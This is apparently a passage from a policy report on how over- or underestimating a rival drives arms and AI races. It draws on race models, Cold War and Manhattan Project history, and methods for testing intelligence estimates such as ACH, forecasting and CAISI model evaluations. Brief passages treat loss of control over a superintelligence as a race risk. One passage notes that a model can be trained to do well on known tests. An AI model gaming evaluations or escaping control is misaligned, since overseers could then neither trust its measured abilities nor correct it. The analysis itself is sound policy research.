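Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information can raise the risk of disaster. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and the higher the maximum, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners. Their formulas give these risks for two teams with enmity of 1.

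| Maximum capability | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

A team that learns it is weak cuts corners to compensate, and two teams that learn they are close both cut corners. When skill matters a lot, two teams are more often close than both weak, so the last column has the highest risks. When enmity is lower, sharing information can be safer than letting each team know only its own capability.

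This result applies to teams that lack information, not to teams that are mistaken. The model's uninformed teams still know the true range of capabilities and reason correctly from it. A government that is sure its weak rival has a capability of 0.7 is mistaken, and learning the truth would let it slow down.

The model also assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model of two states, the chance of winning depends on the lead and on a number they call decisiveness:

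chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−decisiveness × lead))

A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 65 per cent if it is 6 and 99 per cent if it is 50. States usually take more risks as decisiveness rises, because a small gain in speed then increases their chance of winning by more.

Revealing both sides' capabilities leads states to compete less if they discover a wide gap, but to cut their precautions sharply if they discover they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where enmity is 0.9, disclosure makes the race safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that. Disclosure should therefore help most early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work.

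In the model, both states know how decisive the race is, neither can raise its budget, and a disaster would hurt both equally. The model also fixes what each state learns, so neither can bluff, spy or choose what to reveal. In one extension, the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own caution while the other shares the benefit.

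*Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests another way that exaggerating a rival can do harm. In its model, a state that is behind and not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. A leader that overrates such a state may cut its own precautions to guard against a risk the laggard would not have taken.

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite South Africa as a case where secrecy prevented a race. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had several more by 1990, but because it hid them, no rival hurried to respond. The example is suggestive, though few of the country's neighbours could have built a bomb even if they had known about the weapons.

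### Surprise and the late rush

Before the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957, the American government knew they were working on a satellite but underestimated their progress. President Eisenhower saw no need to hurry the American programme. After the launch he made it a priority again, and the United States launched its first satellite in January 1958, about two months after a failed attempt. By the mid-1960s the government was spending more than 4 per cent of the federal budget on NASA.

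The complacency did little direct harm, because the Americans were only four months late. It did more damage when their underestimate became an argument for believing high estimates of Soviet missile strength. During the missile gap debate, Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* warned that Soviet progress "has been underestimated before, can be underestimated again", and urged the government to build Minuteman, a new ICBM, and Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, as fast as it could.

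A four-month delay could matter much more in a race that gives the winner a lasting advantage. American policymakers who took comfort in China's lag risked such a delay, and also risked overreacting when Moonshot surprised them by announcing Kimi K3 in July 2026.

### American missiles after the gap

The missile gap is a good test of what happens when a government learns it has overestimated its rival. According to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*, McNamara remarked soon after taking office in 1961 that the Russians probably had no more ICBMs than the United States. He later said in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he had thought at the time the Air Force was misreading the data. By September 1961, a new National Intelligence Estimate had confirmed that the Soviet force was small.

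McNamara nevertheless recommended 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 36 submarines carrying 16 missiles each. Carl Kaysen, who worked for Kennedy at the White House, recalled in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he and Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, thought these numbers were at least twice as high as they should be, and that five or six hundred Minuteman missiles would be enough. In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, Taylor told Kennedy that the armed services thought the programme too small and several of the president's own staff thought it too big.

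The doubts continued for years. In November 1963, *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22* reported Kaysen's view that 950 Minuteman missiles could do almost the same job as 1,200, though Kaysen did not press for a cut. A few weeks later the budget director, Kermit Gordon, told President Johnson that the need for more than 950 was "questionable" (*Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*).

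By September 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 Polaris launchers. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) said that the forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He defended having the extra weapons by arguing that "security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case".

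In both race models, a leader that discovers it is far ahead slows down. The United States discovered in 1961 that it was far ahead, but it kept building missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the build-up to the belief that the United States was behind. That is plausible for the rush of the late 1950s, but it can't directly explain why McNamara wanted 1,000 missiles when he no longer believed this, or perhaps never had.

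The indirect effects of the missile-gap scare probably mattered more. The scare had helped to start the missile programmes, and Kennedy had campaigned on American weakness. Once the gap disappeared, he found a new reason to build. After an official described the size of the American arsenal to businessmen in Virginia, Kennedy said he would do whatever it took "to protect our lead", according to Reeves in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*. Correcting a government's estimate won't slow it down if it treats both being behind and being ahead as reasons to build.

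McNamara could reasonably reply that missiles take years to build, so he had to plan for a larger Soviet force, which did arrive by the end of the decade. A deterrence theorist would say the Soviet growth justified his caution, while a spiral theorist would say his caution helped cause it. The briefing paper *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* partly supports the second view. It argued that the supposed gap had mainly led to an American build-up that left the Soviets worse off than before, which would have given them a strong reason to catch up. But Oleg Penkovsky had warned in 1961, before most of the American missiles existed, that the Soviet Union would eventually have many. The American build-up probably made the Soviet one faster or larger, but is unlikely to have been the only cause.

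The competition in numbers eventually ended. A document at the National Security Archive shows that Washington planned to reach 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine-launched missiles by 1968, then hold both figures steady until 1972 and improve the missiles instead by giving them larger payloads.

### The fear of a German bomb

American and British scientists began work on the atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany would build one first, but Germany never came close. In 1947 *Newsweek* quoted Albert Einstein as saying that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

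This was a reasonable mistake. The Allies could not see the German programme, and a bomb might have decided the war, so even a small chance of German success justified a large effort. It is also hard to call the fear self-serving, since the scientists who held it, several of them refugees from the Nazis, had good reason to hope it was wrong.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Manhattan Project to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much a given effort would achieve. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast when their bombs would be ready. They increased spending to 0.4 per cent of the American economy in 1944. This fits their model's prediction that states race harder when effort is more likely to succeed.

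The evidence that the Manhattan Project's scientists neglected safety is weaker, because they studied the small risk of an enormous disaster before accepting it. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and asked for a delay so that the team could do more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, although some went on worrying until the first test in July 1945.

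When the United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, Germany had been out of the war for about ten weeks, so fear of a German bomb can't explain the decision to go ahead. The project had its own momentum, and the war with Japan gave it another purpose. Like the American missile programme, it continued after the belief that had started it was gone. It also helped the Soviet Union, which few Americans had thought of as the competition, because what Soviet spies learned from it probably saved the Soviet bomb programme a year or two.

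### Whether a belief can start an AI race

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to build it would be a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather that nobody raced and will race only if it expects the other to. The paper assumes, as supporters of racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, a rival might attack the project before it was finished, the winner might lose control of a system stronger than any army, and whoever did control it could escape democratic checks at home.

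A made-up example shows why beliefs matter so much in a trust dilemma. The numbers are what each outcome is worth to one government.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Government races | 3 | 2 |

This government should hold back if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will do the same. If an intelligence report lowers that estimate from 70 to 60 per cent, it should race. A rival with the same preferences will race too once it finds out. Both end up with 2 instead of 4, and each can say that it was right about the other.

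If racing against a rival that held back were worth 5 instead of 3, the government should race whatever it believed the rival would do. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and misreading the rival would not change the government's decision.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that American talk of a race could push China into one, but they present no evidence that it has yet. Their prediction would be stronger if Chinese officials had begun a crash programme and cited American plans as the reason.

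### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues find little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see much less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and nothing in China's public statements or behaviour that clearly points to that goal. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which can use the story to argue against regulation.

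China's public statements are weak evidence, because a government that meant to win quietly would also say little. They may also be changing. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 news report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

Beijing's handling of Nvidia's chips is more informative. A government that wanted superintelligence as soon as possible would hardly have kept hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting in Hong Kong while its companies were short of computing power. Refusing the chips slowed Chinese AI, which is strong evidence against an all-out race but weaker evidence against a longer one, in which China accepts a delay now to build up its own chip industry. American policy has also been inconsistent with an all-out race, because a government racing at full speed would not have offered its rival the H200.

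Chinese companies are nevertheless competing. Moonshot's best model was only about three months behind the American frontier in December 2026. The evidence supports a close commercial race and a determined state effort to make advanced chips, but not a Chinese government programme to reach superintelligence first.

### The case for racing

Those who want the United States to race think holding back is more dangerous than racing. President Trump said in 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended that the government fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

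Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more careful argument in June 2024. He wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use part of the lead for safety. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports him, since a leader in it chooses more safety when its lead is bigger. But the leader has to know how far ahead it is. If American officials think China is closer than it is, they will believe they have no lead to use.

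Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would use a lead to work on safety, because the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended. They also think Aschenbrenner was too confident that China would let the United States build superintelligence first without going to war. Two of the three had written against racing in 2025, so they already had a position on the question, but their objections are serious.

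The trust dilemma also helps explain why some people would race even if they thought China probably wasn't racing. Suppose that falling behind a racing rival is worth −10 instead of 0, because the loss would be permanent. The government should then hold back only if it is at least 92 per cent sure that its rival will. Now suppose that a race is also nearly as bad, at −8 instead of 2, because it would probably end in a loss of control. The threshold then falls back to two thirds. People who agree on how likely China is to race can therefore disagree about whether to race, because some are more afraid of falling behind permanently and others of losing control.

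*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 simulation games in which people played governments and AI companies. The companies generally stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often neglected it in private, and the losing side often used force to stop the winner from deploying its technology. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach, and players often cheated on them. These findings are the impressions of the people who ran the games. Because the rules put players in something like a race from the start, the games are better evidence of how people behave once they think they are racing than of whether a race will begin.

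*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes a position between the two camps. It agrees that the United States must stop autocratic states from using AI to dominate the world, but argues that any government project should be able to abandon the race if it can't make the technology safe. The project would include a group that tracks rivals' progress. That group would be useful only if it could report that a rival was far behind, even though such a report would weaken the case for the project that employed it.

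## Methods for testing a reading of a rival

An official who has staked his reputation on an export ban can still find out whether it is working. The easiest precaution is to decide, before the rival reacts, what would change his mind.

Suppose a government bans the sale of its best AI chips to a rival but still offers it a weaker one. Before the ban starts, officials write down how likely each of the rival's possible responses would be if the ban were hurting its AI industry, and how likely each would be if the ban were not. The figures here are invented, but real ones would come from the rival's past conduct.

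| Response in the first year | Probability if the ban hurts | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival government protests | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| It says nothing | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Its companies pay at least double the old price for smuggled chips | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 |
| They do not | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| It lets companies buy the weaker chip | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.3 |
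| It refuses the weaker chip | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

By writing this table, the officials have agreed to count silence, ordinary prices and a refusal against the ban. They think a rival short of chips would usually take whatever it could get, though it might refuse in order to protect its own chipmakers.

If they start 50 per cent sure that the ban hurts, a protest, doubled prices and purchases of the weaker chip would together raise that to 86 per cent. A protest, ordinary prices and a refusal to buy the weaker chip would lower it to 21 per cent, no matter how loud the protest was.

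Multiplying the ratios is safe only if one response doesn't help to cause another. A refusal can push prices up whether or not the foreign ban hurts. In 2026 the asking price of Nvidia servers in China tripled while Beijing was keeping most H200 chips out. In the example, multiplying the ratios for a protest, doubled prices and a refusal seems to make the officials 69 per cent sure that the ban hurts. But if prices would double after a refusal with a probability of 0.7 when the ban hurts and 0.5 when it does not, the ratio for doubled prices falls from 4 to 1.4, and the officials should be only 44 per cent sure.

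Some experimental evidence supports the general idea. In a 1984 experiment, Lord, Lepper and Preston told people to imagine how they would have responded if a piece of evidence had pointed the other way. This made people less inclined to dismiss evidence they disagreed with (described in Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019, *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*).

The method works poorly when predictions are vague. In Dhami and colleagues' own trial, 18 intelligence analysts listed 68 future observations that would bear on their conclusions, but 27 of those observations could have either supported or undermined the conclusion, depending on the circumstances. "China invests more in chips" has this problem, while "A smuggled H200 costs at least twice the American price on 1 June" is much harder to reinterpret.

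Officials can also set tests they expect their reading to pass. A rival that learns what is on the list can stage the easier responses, so it makes sense to keep the list secret but leave a dated copy with someone who has no stake in the ban.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed a more elaborate method, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), and described it in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst draws a grid with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, then marks whether each piece fits each explanation. After setting aside evidence that fits every explanation equally well, the analyst chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it, checks whether the choice depends on a few doubtful items, and lists what to look for next.

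The grid is meant to stop people from collecting evidence for the explanation they already favour. China's reluctance to buy Nvidia chips, for example, would drop out because it fits all five proposed explanations.

Dhami and colleagues tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They trained a random half in the method for half a day, then gave everyone the same puzzle. The analysts had to judge which of four tribes a man came from. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the region's population. The analysts had 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, and knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. The right answer was the tribe with 30 per cent of the population, because there was a 46 per cent chance that he belonged to it, higher than for any other tribe.

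| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the population shares | 12% | 52% |
| Took account of how informative each fact was | 80% | 32% |
| Checked whether the answer depended on their assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier scoring | 64% | 100% of the 16 whose work could be checked |

ACH changed how the analysts worked, in some ways for the better, but it barely changed how many were right. It also seems to have led them to ignore the population shares, which the method has no step for using. Only five of the 25 trained analysts judged each tribe solely by the evidence against it, as the method requires.

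A trial of 50 people could easily miss a modest benefit, and these analysts had been in the job for only 14 months on average. Still, the puzzle should have suited the method, because it was much tidier than real intelligence work, with every explanation supplied and no false information.

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reported an earlier experiment, with only 24 people, in which ACH reduced bias among those with no experience of analysis but not among those with some. Another British experiment tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to intelligence staff, using a case adapted from American intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. The method had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias, or on people's tendency to give too much weight to what they read first or last.

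One reason for these results may be that counting the evidence against an explanation is a poor substitute for Bayes' rule. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure of one explanation and gives a second the remaining 10 per cent. The analyst then learns two facts, each half as likely under the first explanation as under the second. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the first fall from 9:1 to 2.25:1, so it is still 69 per cent likely. An analyst using ACH would count both facts against the first explanation and neither against the second, and so would choose the second.

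The method does little to protect against self-interest, because the analyst still decides which explanations to include and how to mark the evidence. It is probably most useful for exposing disagreements. If the official who runs a ban marks "the rival protested" as inconsistent with the ban being harmless and a colleague does not, they can debate that entry in the grid.

### Scored forecasts and rival teams

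The same 50 analysts also gave probabilities for each tribe, but many gave figures that did not add up to 100 per cent. In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) adjusted each analyst's figures so that they did, then combined the figures of different analysts. This cut the average error by 61 per cent, whereas ACH had not improved accuracy.

Combining forecasts works when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. It would have done little to correct the American estimates of Soviet missiles in February 1960, which were all far too high.

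Scoring forecasts also discourages exaggeration. Suppose a minister privately thinks a ban has a 50 per cent chance of working. If he says 50 per cent, his Brier score, where lower is better, will be 0.25 whether or not the ban works. If he says 90 per cent, he can expect an average score of 0.41. This gives an analyst whose promotion depends on the score a reason to be honest, though a minister may accept a bad score in return for a good headline.

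A forecaster's score is a poor measure of skill until it covers many questions. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time will match or beat someone who is right 80 per cent of the time in more than a fifth of ten-question tests, but almost never in 100-question tests. Few officials make 100 forecasts about one rival's chips, and many of the important forecasts can't be scored for decades. Agencies can instead ask about things that will become public, such as whether a Chinese model will lead a particular index by a certain date. These questions are easier to score but may be less important than questions about secrets.

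Governments also set up rival teams to challenge an estimate, but they may pick the members for their views, as the organisers of Team B did in 1976. Suppose a panel of pessimists would report a serious threat with probability 0.98 if the threat were real and 0.8 if it were not. An alarming report then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. A reassuring report would have a ratio of 0.1, making it strong evidence that the threat is not serious.

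A government should pay most attention when a team's findings disappoint the people who chose it. It could also appoint two teams with opposite leanings and ask both for probabilities on the same questions. Agreement between them would be informative, and later events would help settle their disagreements. But if both teams rely on the same poor data, they may agree on something false.

### Measuring what the rival has

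Satellite photographs in 1961 did more than better arguments to end the belief in a missile gap. For AI, the closest equivalent is testing the rival's models, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, does with Chinese models.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 that April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. By the results DeepSeek had published, it was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI uses a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

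chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + exp(−(capability − difficulty)))

A computer finds the model capabilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's capability scale, every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

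The gap depended heavily on the type of test. On three mathematics contests, V4 scored 96 or 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. On two tests with unpublished questions, V4 scored 44 and 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 and 79. DeepSeek may have prepared V4 for the published tests, but the contests were also too easy to separate the best models. V4 also did badly on a hacking test that CAISI did not class as unpublished, so preparation is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

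CAISI fixed its set of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 look worst. It still chose which tests to include and how much each would count. It gave five subjects equal weight, so one set of abstract puzzles counted as much as all three mathematics contests together.

Test scores are also weak evidence of how a model will behave in use. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. CAISI can test only the models it can get, so a company that kept its best model private would look weaker than it was. No test of V4 could show what the Chinese government wanted to do with it.

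Counting chips can give some warning of unreleased models, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think this probably lets governments see a good deal of each other's AI projects, though they add that this visibility could change. They still list how to measure the American lead as an open research question.

Each way of counting has a weakness. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 100 large AI chips. If its yield, the share of chips that work, is 26 per cent, it makes 260,000 working chips a month, compared with 500,000 at a yield of 50 per cent. An outsider who knows everything about the factory except its yield could therefore be wrong by nearly a factor of two.

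Power use provides a check that doesn't depend on yield. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, a data centre that draws 150 megawatts can run about 100,000 of them. If the country's data centres draw enough power for only half the chips that analysts think it has made, either the yield estimate is too high or many chips are in storage, as Nvidia's were in Hong Kong.

But an electricity meter can't distinguish a new chip from an old one that uses as much power, or show whether a data centre is training a model or answering customers' questions. A count of sites inside China would also miss the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

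### Who does the measuring

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. President Trump's AI plan had ordered such evaluations, and the announcement describes CAISI as part of the effort to advance American leadership in AI.

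CAISI has nevertheless published results that its superiors probably did not want. In September 2025 it found that an American model cost 35 per cent less to use, on average, than DeepSeek's best model of similar ability. In May 2026 it reported that V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. The finding changed between the two reports even though CAISI's interest had not. CAISI also wrote in November 2025 that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model at the time, was a sign of "growing depth" in China's AI industry, though it still trailed the leading American models.

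An assessment by a second government with less at stake is a better check. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier in hacking skills by four to seven months in mid-2026. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. These figures cover one skill and a different model, so they can't confirm CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap for V4, but they support its finding that Chinese models trail American ones.

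Britain is a close American ally, and the two countries' institutes sometimes work together. Their joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), put K3 "significantly below" the latest leading models at hacking. An institute in a country that sells no chips and trains no leading models would be even more independent, though it might struggle to get the expertise.

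The same principle could apply within a government. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a national AI project should have a team that estimates risks but doesn't manage them, and a formal way for technical staff to dissent anonymously through a representative. A separate team would usually know less about the programme than the people who run it. Separation also doesn't remove every interest that could bias the estimates. The CIA overestimated the Soviet missile force even though it commanded no missiles itself.

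### Talking to the rival

A government can also test its reading by asking the rival directly. On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans had kept chip controls out of the proposal. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on the system at the White House later that month, although Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

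In November Bessent said a new dialogue on AI should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

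The channel could give each side a new way to deceive the other. A false alert might persuade a rival to halt work on a promising model. Silence could be more dangerous, because officials may treat it as good news. Suppose a Chinese laboratory has a 20 per cent chance of a serious incident in a given year. If there is an 80 per cent chance that Beijing would report such an incident, a year of silence lowers the chance that one has happened to about 5 per cent. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that Beijing would report it, the chance that one has happened is still about 18 per cent. American officials who assumed the first reporting rate when the second was true would greatly underestimate the risk.

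Exchanging testing methods carries a similar risk. A company that knows how a foreign government will test its model can train the model to do well on the test, which is why CAISI keeps some of its questions private. Meetings can also mislead the people who attend them, as when Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in 1938 and decided that Hitler would keep his word.

Governments have deceived each other without any special channel, as Khrushchev did when he misled the Americans about his missiles in public speeches. Distrust can do as much damage as deception, and assurances don't always overcome it, as Truman found with China in 1950.

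Alerts therefore need checking, but the objection is a poor reason to refuse the channel. If a Chinese alert involved a model with public weights, American engineers could run the model and try to reproduce the fault. They could not do this with an unreleased model, and Chinese engineers would have the same difficulty with most American alerts, because the leading American companies keep their weights secret.
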